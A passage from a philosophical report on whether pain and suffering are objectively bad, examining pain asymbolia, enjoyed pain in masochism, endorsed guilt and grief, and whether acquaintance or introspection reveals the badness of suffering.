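*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner et al., 1999) reports a case close to the reverse of asymbolia. A stroke had damaged the right side of a 57-year-old man's brain just behind the central groove, where the cortex receives sensations from the left side of the body. When the researchers stimulated the skin on his left side with a laser, he found the stimulus unpleasant but could not say where it was.

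Grahek described this case as painfulness without pain, the opposite of asymbolia. It involves only one patient, though, and many readers think he had an ordinary pain that he could not locate, much as someone can have a toothache without knowing which tooth hurts. The testing was also incomplete. The researchers asked him to lift the index finger of the opposite hand whenever he felt something. His left hand was too impaired for him to place its finger correctly in the timing device, so reaction times are missing for six stimuli to his healthy right hand.

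*Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved as if in pain during seizures but reported no pain sensation. We can learn less from these cases, because the behaviour may have been part of the seizure, without any unpleasant feeling.

Neither case matters much to the realist, because grief already shows that unpleasantness can occur without pain sensation. She is more concerned with the patients who have the sensation but do not seem to mind it.

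### Is pain bad in itself?

The philosopher Richard Hall and others have concluded that pain is not intrinsically bad. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, summarises an argument of this kind by Sascha Fink, who points out that an itch is unpleasant without being painful and that, for people who eat a lot of chilli, the burning in the mouth is painful without being unpleasant. The blog replies that these examples may be too mild to count, since an itch might not be bad enough to be called a pain and chilli might scarcely hurt a mouth that is used to it. Asymbolia is a stronger example because the stimuli are severe.

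The argument from asymbolia is that pain is not bad in itself, because if it were, every pain would be bad, whoever had it and whatever else was going on in that person's mind. The asymbolic patient who laughs at a needle is in pain, but there is nothing bad about her pain apart from the injury it may warn of.

A realist can accept almost all of this and reply, as she did to Street, that she never claimed the sensation itself was bad. Suppose the laughing patient gave two ratings, as the cook did, with 7 for the sensation and 0 for its unpleasantness. The realist's claim is about unpleasantness, and this patient reports none. She already needed this distinction to explain why grief is bad, so she is not inventing it to escape the counterexample. Bain, for example, accepts that asymbolic patients have pains that are not unpleasant, and in *Why Take Painkillers?* (2017) he argues that the unpleasantness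 of pain is bad, and not merely because of what it leads to.

Griffith and Kind also object to Grahek that if pain consists of a sensation together with its unpleasantness, the sensation alone is not pain, so asymbolic patients are not in pain. Grahek could answer that pain, like many kinds in biology, is a kind whose members usually but not always have all the typical features. The realist doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the patients are in pain, their pain lacks the part she thinks is bad, and if they are not, they are not counterexamples to her view.

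So this argument fails against hedonic value realism, but it doesn't follow that asymbolia supports the realist. Realists and antirealists can both expect the badness to disappear exactly when the unpleasantness does, so this pattern doesn't show that the unpleasantness itself is what is bad. The antirealist thinks pain is bad because people dislike it, so she expects it not to be bad for a patient who doesn't dislike it.

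Asymbolia does bear on Pearce's practical plans, because it gives some idea of what happens when unpleasantness goes and nothing replaces it. Berthier's patients stayed in contact with things that were injuring them. Pearce would replace unpleasantness with gradients of bliss. But the patients are only a rough guide to life without suffering, because they also ignored spoken warnings, which someone who merely lacked unpleasant pain could still act on.

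### Three accounts of what is missing

Whether the realist's reply works depends on whether the patient's second number really is zero, which philosophers dispute. Bain explains the two possibilities with a comparison borrowed from Emma Fox. When an asymbolic patient ignores a needle, it might be as if a security system had detected an intruder but not sounded the alarm, or as if the alarm had sounded and nobody had responded.

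Grahek thinks ordinary pain combines a sensation with a component that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act, and that asymbolic patients have only the sensation. This account fits realism well. But Bain points out that, while it explains why a patient feels no unpleasantness when he touches a flame, it doesn't explain why he fails to jump out of the way of a lorry. People born without the capacity for pain try to avoid injury when they know it is coming.

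In *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015), Colin Klein explains the wider pattern by proposing that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On his imperative theory, pain is a command to protect the body. The asymbolic patient receives the command but does not take it as addressed to her, like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and assumes he means somebody else. Klein therefore thinks that asymbolia reveals a good deal about how people relate to their pains but nothing about the intrinsic nature of pain.

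Bain reads Klein as saying that the patient's pain is just as unpleasant as anyone's. If that is right, the patient is not bothered by pain that is fully unpleasant, and this is the account that would be a problem for the realist. Griffith and Kind instead describe Klein's theory as identifying pain with a command, and suffering with a separate set of negative feelings about the command. On that description, the patient can have pain without suffering, and the realist can easily accept the theory. Whether the theory is a problem for the realist therefore depends on whether unpleasantness belongs to the command or to the feelings about it.

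Bain has three objections to the reading that is a problem for the realist. First, the patients deny that the stimuli are unpleasant, and it would be strange for them to be wrong about that. Second, they don't wince or get angry with people who stick needles into them. Third, it isn't clear why someone who stopped caring about her body should stop wanting an unpleasant experience to end, since the cook might regard her hand as worthless and still hate the throbbing.

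Bain agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about damage to their bodies, and with Grahek that their pain is not unpleasant. He argues that their pain is not unpleasant because they don't care. On his evaluative theory, unpleasant pain represents damage as bad, and he thinks a patient who doesn't care about her body can feel that something is damaging it without the damage striking her as bad. He compares this with fear. If two people watch a rock fall towards a vase and only one of them cares about the vase, only that person is afraid for it.

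Asymbolic patients still drink when they are thirsty, so they evidently care about their bodies in some way, which is a problem for Bain's proposal. One of several replies he suggests is that the lesion destroys the capacity to care about damage but not a separate capacity to care about the body's needs. That is possible, but nobody has tested it. His proposal is still the best explanation of why the patients ignore both needles and lorries.

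On Bain's account the patient's second number is zero, so her case is not a problem for the realist. If nobody could have unpleasant pain without caring about their body, an antirealist might still say that the badness of pain depends on an attitude. But the answer to Street's dilemma applies here too, because the caring would explain why the unpleasant feeling occurs, not why it is bad.

### Feeling all of it and not caring

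A person who felt the full unpleasantness of a burn and was indifferent to it would be a much harder case. Asked for her two ratings, she would sincerely answer 7 and 7, but she would have no wish, however weak or easily outweighed, for it to stop. Ordinary endurance does not count, because the cook who holds still while the nurse cleans her wound would still love to pull her hand away.

Such a patient could threaten hedonic value realism in two ways. If she felt the unpleasantness but had no sense that anything was bad, then unpleasantness would not reveal its own badness to everyone who feels it, and Pearce's central claim would be false. If she was aware that it was bad but still didn't care, the central claim would survive, but his hope would be weakened, because she would understand suffering as directly as anyone can and still not want to end even her own.

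The asymbolic patients are the obvious candidates for having pain that does not bother them. Bain rightly rejects the interpretation that they find the pain unpleasant and are simply tough, although one of Stengel's patients did say he was used to pain after a lifetime of manual labour. Toughness would not explain why such patients ignore a hammer coming towards them, or why they say the stimulus is not unpleasant, rather than unpleasant but bearable. A very tough person would also be likely to wince.

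People who had lobotomies for chronic pain come closer, since they said that they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. Yet they winced and pulled away when something new hurt them, which asymbolic patients do not do. Bain, drawing on the pain researcher Donald Price, argues that the operation reduced their anxiety about the chronic pain and its causes without making it less unpleasant. The cook's bad night involved both throbbing and worry. If a surgeon had removed only the worry, she would have been much calmer and might well have said that she no longer minded the pain, but she would probably still have accepted a painkiller. To count as the hard case, a lobotomy patient would have to be unmoved by the unpleasantness as well as free of worry, and the reports do not establish that.

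Patients on morphine sometimes say, at least for a while, that the pain is still there but doesn't bother them. Emergency room doctors apparently hear this often, so it is much better attested than asymbolia. It is also hard to interpret, because the patients are heavily drugged and "it doesn't bother me" could mean that the unpleasantness has gone or that they have stopped caring about it. Separate ratings of intensity and unpleasantness would help, but those that exist do not show that opioids always remove the unpleasantness and leave the sensation. In an experiment with painful stimulation of the tooth pulp, fentanyl, another opioid, made the pain less intense but not less unpleasant.

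The remaining candidates are people who feel detached from their own experience. Klein connects asymbolia with depersonalisation, a state in which a person's sensations can seem not to be hers, and *Pain suffering and the self* also describes asymbolic patients as detached from their pain. Suppose somebody directly felt agony, with all its unpleasantness, but did nothing about it because it seemed to belong to a stranger. This would be an awkward case for Pearce in particular, since he denies that it matters whose agony it is. She would have the evidence he thinks is sufficient, but would not be moved by it. However, no report establishes that detached patients feel the unpleasantness in full, and for many of them the detachment may be what takes it away.

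No known patient clearly fits the description. This supports the realist less than it seems to, partly because researchers rarely asked the question that would identify such a person, and partly because some theories rule the patient out in advance. For example, Berthier and colleagues asked three patients when a shock became painful and when it became intolerable, but neither answer is a rating of how unpleasant it was. Hewitt thinks the unpleasantness of pain may itself be a felt aversion, in which case nobody could feel all of it without feeling aversion. She can allow for a patient who feels the aversion and does nothing, like her imaginary woman who smiles and asks for more. But if a patient reported intense unpleasantness and no aversion, both Hewitt and an attitude theorist would have to say that he had misdescribed his experience.

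## Pain that is sought or enjoyed

Asymbolia is rare, but many people enjoy some kind of pain. They eat chillies that make their eyes water or ask for a harder massage, and some pay to be whipped. These cases give the antirealist a simpler argument than asymbolia does. If the badness of pain were an objective fact, pain would be bad for whoever had it. But it isn't bad for people who enjoy it, so its badness must depend on the person.

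The word "masochism" covers several different things, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. Klein (2014) points out in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure* that even people who call themselves masochists like only particular pains in particular circumstances. According to *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, back pain or a broken limb is just as unpleasant for people who practise sadomasochism as for anyone else. So hardly anyone enjoys pain as such, and the objection has to rest on the particular pains that people seek out.

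### Four ways of wanting pain

Some people want pain only as a means. If the cook trains for a marathon, she puts up with aching legs so that she can finish. Klein's example is Mucius Scaevola, the Roman who, according to Livy, held his hand in a fire to intimidate the Etruscans. This worked because everyone could see how awful the pain was. Similarly, kneeling on gravel would not work as penance for someone who found it comfortable. According to Next Big Idea Club's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods*, choosing to suffer can also show toughness or serve as a cry for help. These cases don't support the objection, because the pain serves its purpose only if it is unpleasant or, in the cook's case, despite being unpleasant.

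In other cases a greater pleasure accompanies the pain. Some painful activities release endorphins, which cause mild euphoria, and sexual arousal makes people less sensitive to pain. The review of sadomasochism cites an experiment in which vaginal stimulation to the point of orgasm doubled women's pain thresholds. A realist can say that the pain is bad, though less bad than it would otherwise have been, and that the pleasure is good. The person may be better off overall, as she may be when she eats a delicious meal in an uncomfortable chair.

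People also enjoy mild pains for their own sake, as when someone keeps pressing a sore tooth with her tongue. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Klein quotes, noted that most people could draw a needle gently across their skin and truthfully say that they felt pain but did not dislike it. Klein agrees that many minor pains, such as the twinges that make people shift their posture, don't hurt. If so, these pains are sensations without unpleasantness, and they are no more of a problem for the realist than asymbolia is.

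Chilli is less straightforward, because the burn can be strong and most people dislike it at first. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls the liking for such things "benign masochism". He thinks the body reacts as if it were in danger, the mind knows that it isn't, and people enjoy the mismatch. This would explain why nobody seems to enjoy nausea, since it is hard to be sure that nausea is a false alarm. But it also implies that the negative reaction persists while the person enjoys the chilli. Some chilli eaters may therefore be among the hardest cases for the realist, people who seem to enjoy the unpleasantness of a pain itself. Klein thinks such people exist and include some of those who seek out whippings. He points out that some masochists pay more for a whipping than they would for sex, and that they often think the experience would be poorer without the pain.

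### The same heat, painful and pleasant

Laboratory experiments can show how far liking a pain changes how it feels. In *The importance of context* (2013), Leknes, Berna and colleagues got 16 healthy volunteers to rate the same heat as painful in one session and pleasant in another. They first found temperatures that each volunteer felt as warm, moderately painful (49°C on average) and intensely painful (53°C). In the control session, volunteers saw a message that warmth was coming, but half the time they got the moderate pain instead. In the other session, they saw a message that intense heat was coming, and half the time they got the moderate heat, which was now the better outcome.

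The volunteers rated each sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). The moderate heat averaged −1.2 in the control session and +1.1 when they had expected worse. In the second case, their skin also showed a smaller stress response, and two brain regions involved in pain were less active.

The moderate heat was the same in both sessions, but afterwards the volunteers rated its intensity at 5.3 out of 10 in the control session and 3.4 in the other, so the sensation itself seems to have weakened. An antirealist might say that the same pain was bad in one session and good in the other, but if the experience changed, the realist can reply that its value changed with it.

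It is less clear how the experience changed, because the scale ran from pain to pleasure and could not record both at once. Leknes and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may have had mixed feelings and reported the total. A rating of +1 could mean only faint pleasure, or considerable relief on top of a sting that was still unpleasant.

Kamping, Andoh and colleagues, in *Contextual modulation of pain in masochists*, compared 16 masochists, who all included pain in more than half of their sexual activity, with 16 controls. A laser delivered pinprick-like pain to the back of the hand, at a strength each person had rated about 3 or 4 out of 10. When participants had nothing to look at, the masochists' average ratings were 2.4 for intensity and 2.2 for unpleasantness, not significantly different from the controls' 3.0 and 2.7.

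When the researchers showed pictures of masochistic scenes during the laser pulses, the masochists rated the pain as less intense and less unpleasant than the controls did. The differences were fairly large, at 0.72 standard deviations for intensity and 0.82 for unpleasantness. The groups did not differ in this way when they saw neutral, pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Brain scans suggested that, with the masochistic pictures, the masochists processed the sensory side of the pain more than its emotional side. Kamping and colleagues propose that the parietal operculum, a region of cortex next to the insula, dampens the emotional side.

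This looks like evidence that masochists enjoy pain partly because it is less unpleasant for them at the time. However, the controls rated the pictures 3.4 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), while the masochists rated them 6.2. Negative moods can affect how people perceive pain, so some of the difference in unpleasantness may have come from the controls feeling worse. The pain was also mild, and looking at pictures in a scanner is very different from being whipped by someone you trust.

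An earlier experiment by Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, is hard to reconcile with Kamping's finding that masochists found pain about as unpleasant as anyone else did when there was no masochistic context. Pollok's team gave laser pain to ten masochists and to controls, also with no sexual or masochistic context. The masochists rated its intensity at 3.1 out of 10 and the controls at 4.3, which was not a significant difference. But on a scale from −10 (extremely unpleasant) to +10 (highly pleasant), the masochists averaged +4.5 and the controls −1.5.

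The conflict may be due to chance, because the groups were small, or to the scales. Kamping and colleagues asked only how unpleasant the pain was, so a masochist who felt a slight sting and enjoyed it could have answered 2 on their scale and +4 on Pollok's. *Gaining the Upper Hand*, a later study of sadomasochism and chronic pain, describes a finding by Defrin and colleagues that fits the second explanation. The masochists Defrin's group studied rated pain outside sadomasochism about as unpleasant as controls did, but reported more pleasure from it.

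### Pleasure in the unpleasantness

A realist can explain enjoyed pain in at least three ways. One is to say that the pain is no longer unpleasant, as with Street's patient and his miracle drug. This is plausible for the mildest pains, and perhaps for some of Leknes's volunteers, but much less so for someone who gasps and flinches under a whip.

She can say instead that the experience includes both unpleasantness, which is bad, and a good feeling. Hewitt's theory suits this reply, because on her view the badness of a feeling is pro tanto and the values of good and bad feelings add up. Suppose that a whipping has an unpleasantness of 4 and a pleasure of 7. The masochist is 3 points better off than he would be without it, although the 4 points of unpleasantness still count against the whipping.

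An objector might ask whether he should then take a pill that removes the unpleasantness. Most masochists would presumably refuse. By this arithmetic, refusing would be a mistake if the pleasure survived without the unpleasantness. But if the pleasure depends on it, the pill would remove both, leaving him with nothing instead of 3, and he is right to refuse.

Klein thinks masochism is more than a pleasure combined with a pain. He might enjoy a film at a favourite shabby cinema and want to keep its painful seats as part of its charm, but this is not a masochistic pleasure. Klein also rejects Fred Feldman's suggestion that it is enough to be pleased *that* one is in pain. A patient who wakes from an operation might be delighted that his leg hurts, because it means the surgeons did not amputate, but he takes no pleasure in how the pain feels.

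Klein's account has three levels. There is a state such as the sting of the whip, the person feels it as painful, and the person feels that painfulness as pleasant. By "painfulness" Klein means a felt quality that burns share with grief and extreme hunger, which is close to what this report calls unpleasantness. Painfulness is usually not pleasant, so Klein has to explain why it sometimes is. His answer, the penumbral theory, is that people enjoy being at the edge of what they can bear. A child, for example, keeps wiggling a loose tooth until it hurts too much, then backs off. Being at the edge may be pleasant because it is new, takes self-control, shows trust in the person holding the whip, or gives a feeling of personal growth.

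Klein admits that being at the edge of what one can bear is not always enjoyable. Someone can go through a grim historical museum, taking in as much horror as he can stand, and get no pleasure from it.

Survey evidence fits Klein's theory only in part. Of the American internet users who answered questions about their limits, 59 per cent agreed that their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could put up with, and 43 per cent said much the same about the burn of chilli. But only 24 per cent said that their favourite massage, one of Klein's standard examples, was the most painful they could stand, and only 29 per cent did among those who clearly liked painful massages. Pollok's masochists are also a problem for him, because they liked a pain that they rated at 3 out of 10, far from the limit of what they could bear. He could reply that they were enjoying a mild pain sensation and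 not its painfulness, but he would then have to give up some of his everyday examples.

Even if Klein is right, his account doesn't refute the realist. Klein holds that pain still motivates the masochist to protect himself, although the pleasure keeps him from acting on it. The pain is therefore still unpleasant, and the masochist enjoys that unpleasantness. But enjoying something doesn't show that it isn't bad. A spiteful man may enjoy his rival's toothache, and the toothache is still bad. The masochist's pleasure is more innocent than spite because the pain is his own, but the realist can still say that enjoying the pain doesn't stop it from being bad. Some of Klein's explanations involve self-control, and these require the pain to stay unpleasant, because a comfortable sensation takes no self-control to endure.

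### What ratings could settle

Researchers could better tell the three replies apart by asking masochists to rate unpleasantness, pleasure and the wish to stop separately, during pain they seek out and at the strength they prefer. If no unpleasantness is left, its rating should be close to zero. If the experience is a composite, the ratings of unpleasantness and pleasure should both be well above zero. Klein's account predicts this too, along with pleasure peaking just short of the point where the person wants to stop.

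Hypnosis, which can make a pain less unpleasant without making it less intense, could help distinguish Klein's account from a simpler composite account. If a masochist's pleasure fell along with the unpleasantness, that would be good evidence that he had been enjoying the unpleasantness. If the pleasure stayed the same, he had probably been enjoying the sensation or something else about the situation.

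Ratings would still be hard to interpret, because it is odd to call something "unpleasant" while enjoying it. A masochist who rates a pain's unpleasantness at 0 may mean that he feels nothing unpleasant, or only that he likes the whole experience. Instructions and practice with other mixed experiences, such as sad films, might reduce the ambiguity, but they might also teach people to report two feelings when they had noticed only one.

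No rating could show whether the unpleasantness is objectively bad, since realists and antirealists could both accept any of the three replies. The objection from enjoyed pain fails for this reason. It requires someone who feels a pain's full unpleasantness but for whom it is not bad in any respect. High ratings for both unpleasantness and pleasure would show that the person feels the full unpleasantness, but not that it isn't bad for them in any respect.

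### Suffering that people would not give up

The second half might come from people who endorse their suffering without enjoying it. Suppose that in the worst week after her friend's death, a doctor offers the cook a pill that would end her grief by morning. She finds the grief awful, but she refuses because waking up cheerful would feel like a betrayal. Similarly, a driver whose carelessness killed a child may think he deserves his guilt and turn down anything that might dull it. The composite reply doesn't work here, because there need not be any good feeling to set against the bad one.

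The cook's refusal is compatible with the pro tanto badness of her grief. She may think that the grief is bad to go through but that she owes it to her friend. This is harder for a hedonist to accept, because on hedonism loyalty has no value of its own. Hewitt would have to say that the grief leads to better experiences later, or that the cook is making a mistake. But hedonic value realists who are not hedonists can agree with the cook that loyalty outweighs the pain.

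The driver is a more serious challenge. He thinks that his suffering from guilt is exactly what ought to happen and that there is nothing to regret in it, not that something outweighs its badness. He does need it to be bad *for him*, since a pleasant feeling of guilt would be no punishment. But he denies that it is bad that he suffers, and this contradicts Pearce's claim that his agony would be wrong for anyone, anywhere.

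His verdict gives a doctor good reason not to drug him against his will, because he is entitled to decide what happens to him, but that entitlement doesn't make him right about value. A man whose father beat him throughout his childhood might sincerely believe that he deserved every blow, but few people would take his belief as evidence that the beatings weren't bad. One counterexample would refute the claim that all suffering is pro tanto bad, but a sincere verdict is a counterexample only if it is true.

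This answer weakens the realist's position. If sufferers can be wrong when they say that their suffering isn't bad, their testimony is weaker evidence when they say that it is, and Pearce's case relies heavily on how obvious the badness is to the person in agony. The realist's best response is to separate what the driver feels from what he believes about desert. He says that the guilt feels awful, and he thinks nothing is wrong with that only because he believes he deserves it. This response works if being aware that a feeling is awful amounts to being aware that it is bad, which the driver would deny.

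## What it would mean for badness to make itself known

Pearce would presumably reply that the driver already knows his guilt is bad, because the badness of suffering is self-intimating, and that a mistaken theory of punishment keeps him from admitting it. But the claim that suffering makes its own badness known could mean several things, some much easier to believe than others.

In the strict sense, a state is self-intimating if being in it is enough for knowing that one is in it. If pain is self-intimating, no pain goes unnoticed. Self-intimation is easy to confuse with infallibility. A person is infallible about a state if she cannot be mistaken when she believes that she is in it, but she could still be in that state without noticing.

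Self-intimation and infallibility could each hold without the other. Suppose the cook watches a gripping film and forgets her burned hand for ten minutes. If the hand hurt all that time, pain is not self-intimating, though she may still be right whenever she believes she is in pain. (Some philosophers would say that a pain nobody notices is not a pain.) Now suppose someone threatens her with a hot iron but touches her neck with an ice cube, and she briefly mistakes the cold sensation for a hot one. Then she is not infallible about feeling heat, even if she notices every hot sensation she does have. Carlsmith mentions a case like this, which he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

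According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), few if any contemporary philosophers accept either thesis for all mental states. In its example, Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist persuades her that she distrusts her mother, so she is wrong about one attitude and unaware of another. The theses are more plausible for sensations than for attitudes, but even for sensations some philosophers prefer a weaker claim, that anyone who has a sensation is *justified* in believing that she has it, whether or not she forms the belief.

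### Acquaintance and revelation

Acquaintance is awareness of a thing, which is different from knowing that something is the case. The cook infers last night's rain from the wet pavement, and she could be wrong, since somebody might have hosed it down. She is aware of her pain directly, without relying on evidence that could mislead her. Acquaintance involves no judgment or concepts, and she cannot be acquainted with a pain that does not exist.

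Acquaintance is immune to error partly because it involves no claim. When the cook thinks "this is throbbing" or "this is bad", she applies a concept to what she is acquainted with. The philosopher Crispin Wright, following an idea often attributed to Wittgenstein, argues that nobody can genuinely apply a concept unless she could get it wrong. If he is right, the cook could in principle be mistaken in believing that her pain is bad, even though her bare awareness of the pain cannot be mistaken. The realist can still say that this belief is exceptionally safe because the cook is directly aware of the evidence for it.

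The more ambitious thesis of revelation holds that anyone who has an experience is in a position to know its whole nature. Its appeal comes from the idea that sensations are as they seem. A pain that seems agonising is agonising, whereas a stove that looks cold can be hot. But revelation goes well beyond this idea. Many philosophers think that pain is a process in the nervous system, which nobody learns by burning her hand. If they are right, someone who burns her hand learns how pain feels but not its whole nature.

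Hedonic value realists need only the claim that suffering discloses its own badness, not full revelation. They do need some form of acquaintance, but its defenders say little about what acquaintance is. Carlsmith remarks that one defence of direct acquaintance is apparently that we are directly acquainted with it. He still grants direct acquaintance to his opponents because he thinks their argument fails anyway.

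### Four things a burn might disclose

The cook might express what her burn discloses in any of four ways:

- It feels like *this*.
- I hate it.
- It is bad for me.
- It is bad, whatever anybody thinks of it.

People who agree that suffering "reveals itself" may have different items on this list in mind.

When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel for a blood test, hardly anyone doubts that it hurts, yet the baby has no concept of badness and presumably no beliefs about his pain. Researchers treat animals similarly. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* cites a study in which rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, still made the facial expressions that scientists take as a sign of enjoying salt. A rat's face is imperfect evidence of what the rat feels, but a scientist who concludes that the animal enjoys salt is not also concluding that it has a view about whether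 enjoyment is good.

The newborn's case is a problem for strict self-intimation, because *knowing* that one is in pain seems to take more than being in pain. The weaker claims can still be true of him, since he can be acquainted with his pain, and his experience could justify a belief he cannot yet form.

Whether the baby hates the pain depends on what hating is. If it is a felt dislike, as Brax and Hewitt think, the baby can have it, and the dislike is one aspect of how the pain feels. If it is a desire for the pain to stop, he may be unable to feel much of what the desire consists in. Wanting lemonade, for example, consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge if one thinks there is some there, and Paul Boghossian has argued that people could not know states of this kind by inner observation alone. Some philosophers reply that one can recognise a state without identifying everything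 that makes it the state it is. Still, a desire theorist has less reason than a felt-quality theorist to expect that suffering always reveals the sufferer's aversion.

In *Suffering is bad* (2023), Louis Gularte argues that everyone is necessarily disposed to be against their own suffering for its own sake, and that no one can even be indifferent to it while it remains as aversive as it was. If he is right, the hard case from the discussion of asymbolia, a patient who feels all the unpleasantness and does not care, could never occur. But this would show only that people are against their suffering, and an antirealist who thinks suffering is bad *because* people are against it would welcome that result.

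A newborn's pain can be bad for him without his experience revealing that it is. The heel prick makes that minute of his life worse whether or not he can grasp this. To reveal badness, his experience seemingly has to present something as bad. On evaluative theories of pain, which *Towards Affective-Evaluativism* discusses, it presents a state of the body as bad, while on the Self-Experiential View it presents itself as bad. Perhaps neither requires concepts. A stove can look close to a baby who has no concept of distance, and his pain might likewise strike him as bad. But it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish this baby from one whose pain merely feels horrible, since both would scream in the same way.

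The last item is a claim about what would be true if people's attitudes were different. It is hard to see how a feeling could reveal that. Red looks as though it belongs to the tomato, but people looked at red things for thousands of years without finding out whether colour depends on those who see it, so they had to argue about it, and they still do.

A realist can answer that the cook can be aware of objective badness without being aware that it is objective, just as a child can see that a kettle is boiling without any idea that boiling is independent of opinion. This is a good answer, but it changes the role of experience. The cook now learns of the badness from her burn and of its objectivity from a philosophical argument, whereas Pearce told Joy that the experience itself discloses a metric belonging to the world. Pearce's imagined antirealist can also still reject the argument for objectivity.

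### Stern's thesis

The most careful examination of this idea is Bastian Stern's Oxford thesis, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*. Stern examines what he calls the Hedonic-Evaluative Acquaintance Thesis, on which people are acquainted with the evaluative features of their pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and this makes their beliefs about the value of those experiences unusually resistant to sceptical doubt. This is a more modest claim than self-intimation, because it is compatible with a newborn having no such beliefs and the driver having the wrong ones. It implies only that when the cook believes her pain is bad, her belief has a kind of support that most of her other beliefs about value lack.

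Stern distinguishes two important versions of the thesis. One borrows from naïve realism about perception, the theory that when someone sees a stove, the stove itself is part of her experience, rather than an inner picture of it. On this version, the badness of the cook's pain is likewise part of her awareness, so the badness itself supports her belief that the pain is bad. The other starts from introspection, the way people find out what their own experiences are like. Many philosophers think the cook's belief that her pain throbs is secure because she is acquainted with the throbbing, and this version extends the same account to her belief that the pain is bad.

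He rejects both. On introspection, he considers several accounts of acquaintance, picks the one he finds most appealing, and argues that it should not be extended from how experiences feel to how good or bad they are. Yet he defends the Self-Experiential View, so he thinks that unpleasant experiences strike people as bad, and he wants the realists to be right. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Stern writes that he wants to promote pleasure and end suffering if they really have the value they seem to have, but that he cannot see why anyone should care much about goodness in some thinner sense, such as whatever property happens to regulate people's use of the word "good".

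Acquaintance is also hard to use against a sceptic because, by definition, people can only be acquainted with what exists. The cook is acquainted with the badness of her pain only if that badness exists, which a nihilist denies. He can agree that if pain were bad, she might well be acquainted with its badness. Acquaintance may explain how we know that pain is bad, if it is, but appealing to it cannot show that pain is bad.

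### Are people good judges of their own feelings?

So far the discussion has assumed that people are at least right about how their experiences feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks they are often wrong. He suspects that people's judgments about their experience are largely driven by their judgments about the world, which he considers more secure. For example, someone who has just seen a blister on her palm might judge the pain to be worse than she would have with her eyes shut.

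Schwitzgebel's collaboration with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt shows how hard the dispute is to settle. They studied introspection using a method called experience sampling, and after they had carefully analysed the results, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection's reliability and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical. One reason is what Alvin Goldman calls the problem of calibration. A thermometer can be checked against other thermometers, but scientists can identify pain on a brain scan only because they first matched scans with what people reported. They can look for inconsistencies among the reports, but they have no independent way to measure pain. For the same reason, the sceptic cannot show that people are usually wrong about pain.

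The evidence differs in how directly it bears on suffering. The best-known studies, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, found that people were poor at identifying the causes of their choices. In one, subjects explained their preference for a product by its quality, though the products were identical and its position seems to have swayed them. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious sources of people's responses, not their access to their current states. The studies therefore don't threaten the cook's belief that her hand hurts, but they do give some reason to be careful with her belief that she hates the pain *because* it is bad, which is a claim about causes.

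Other examples do concern current experience. Most people think they see clearly across most of their visual field, but clarity drops off quickly away from the centre. This error is more worrying for the realist than mistaking ice for a hot iron, because it lasts and nearly everyone makes it. But people rarely attend to the edges of what they see, whereas severe pain is very hard to ignore.

Slow changes raise a subtler problem, which philosophers discuss as "luminosity". Suppose the cook's throbbing fades over a morning, so gradually that she cannot tell one second from the next. Her belief that it hurts is true at the last second of pain, but she would almost certainly still have that belief a second later, when it would be false. If knowledge requires a wider margin for error than this, she is in pain at that last second without knowing it, and pain is not strictly self-intimating. Hardly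 anything that matters to Pearce depends on this, because a person in agony is nowhere near the point where pain stops.

The old puzzle of the speckled hen matters more to Pearce, because his metric has amounts. Someone who glances at a hen with 48 speckles may have all of them in view and still be unable to say whether there are 48 or 47. If her experience does contain a definite number of speckles, then being acquainted with an experience is not enough for knowing its details. The cook can certainly feel that the burn is worse than a stubbed toe. But, as with the speckles, she may be unable to tell whether it is six times worse, or bad enough to outweigh a fortnight's holiday, even if her experience contains that detail.

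In her work on calibrating introspection, Maja Spener distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and later recollection, and argues that each is reliable for some purposes and not for others. The realist's claim is mainly about passive awareness, such as the cook's awareness of pain the moment her palm touches the stove. Most testimony about suffering comes from attention, which may change the pain, or memory, which may not preserve it. So testimony can be wrong even if the sufferer's awareness at the time was not.

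Doubts about introspection weaken claims about fine comparisons and causes, but they barely affect the cook's belief that her burn feels terrible. They don't bear on the central dispute, because even a person who was never wrong about how her experiences felt would still face the question of whether badness was one of the things she felt.

### Badness over and above the feeling

Carlsmith thinks it is very hard to explain how anyone knows about badness if it is something beyond how pain feels, as non-naturalists hold. On the standard version of the view, non-natural properties cause nothing, so people would have had exactly the same feelings and made the same judgments about value if goodness had belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, or if there had been no goodness.

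Some realists hope that acquaintance solves this problem. Carlsmith notes that few of them have spelled out how, so he reconstructs an argument for them:

1. Pleasure is good, in a sense that no description of how it feels could capture.
2. People are directly acquainted with pleasure.
3. To be directly acquainted with pleasure is to be directly acquainted with all its properties.
4. So people are directly acquainted with its goodness.

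The argument for the badness of pain is the same, with the obvious changes. Carlsmith objects to the third premise. According to the first premise, the goodness of pleasure is *not* a matter of how it feels, so acquaintance might reach every felt quality of pleasure and still miss its goodness. The third premise therefore can't be defended by claiming that pleasure is wholly a matter of how it feels, so that nothing about it could escape the person who feels it.

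The third premise is false as it stands, because the cook's pain could have the property of having started on a Tuesday without her knowing what day it is. A realist could restrict the premise to the pain's own nature, which would make it a form of revelation. But this doesn't help the non-naturalist, who thinks that badness depends on the nature of pain without being part of it. The restricted premise would suit a naturalist much better, although Carlsmith argues that acquaintance gives naturalists little support too, because their case rests on a claim about what "good" means.

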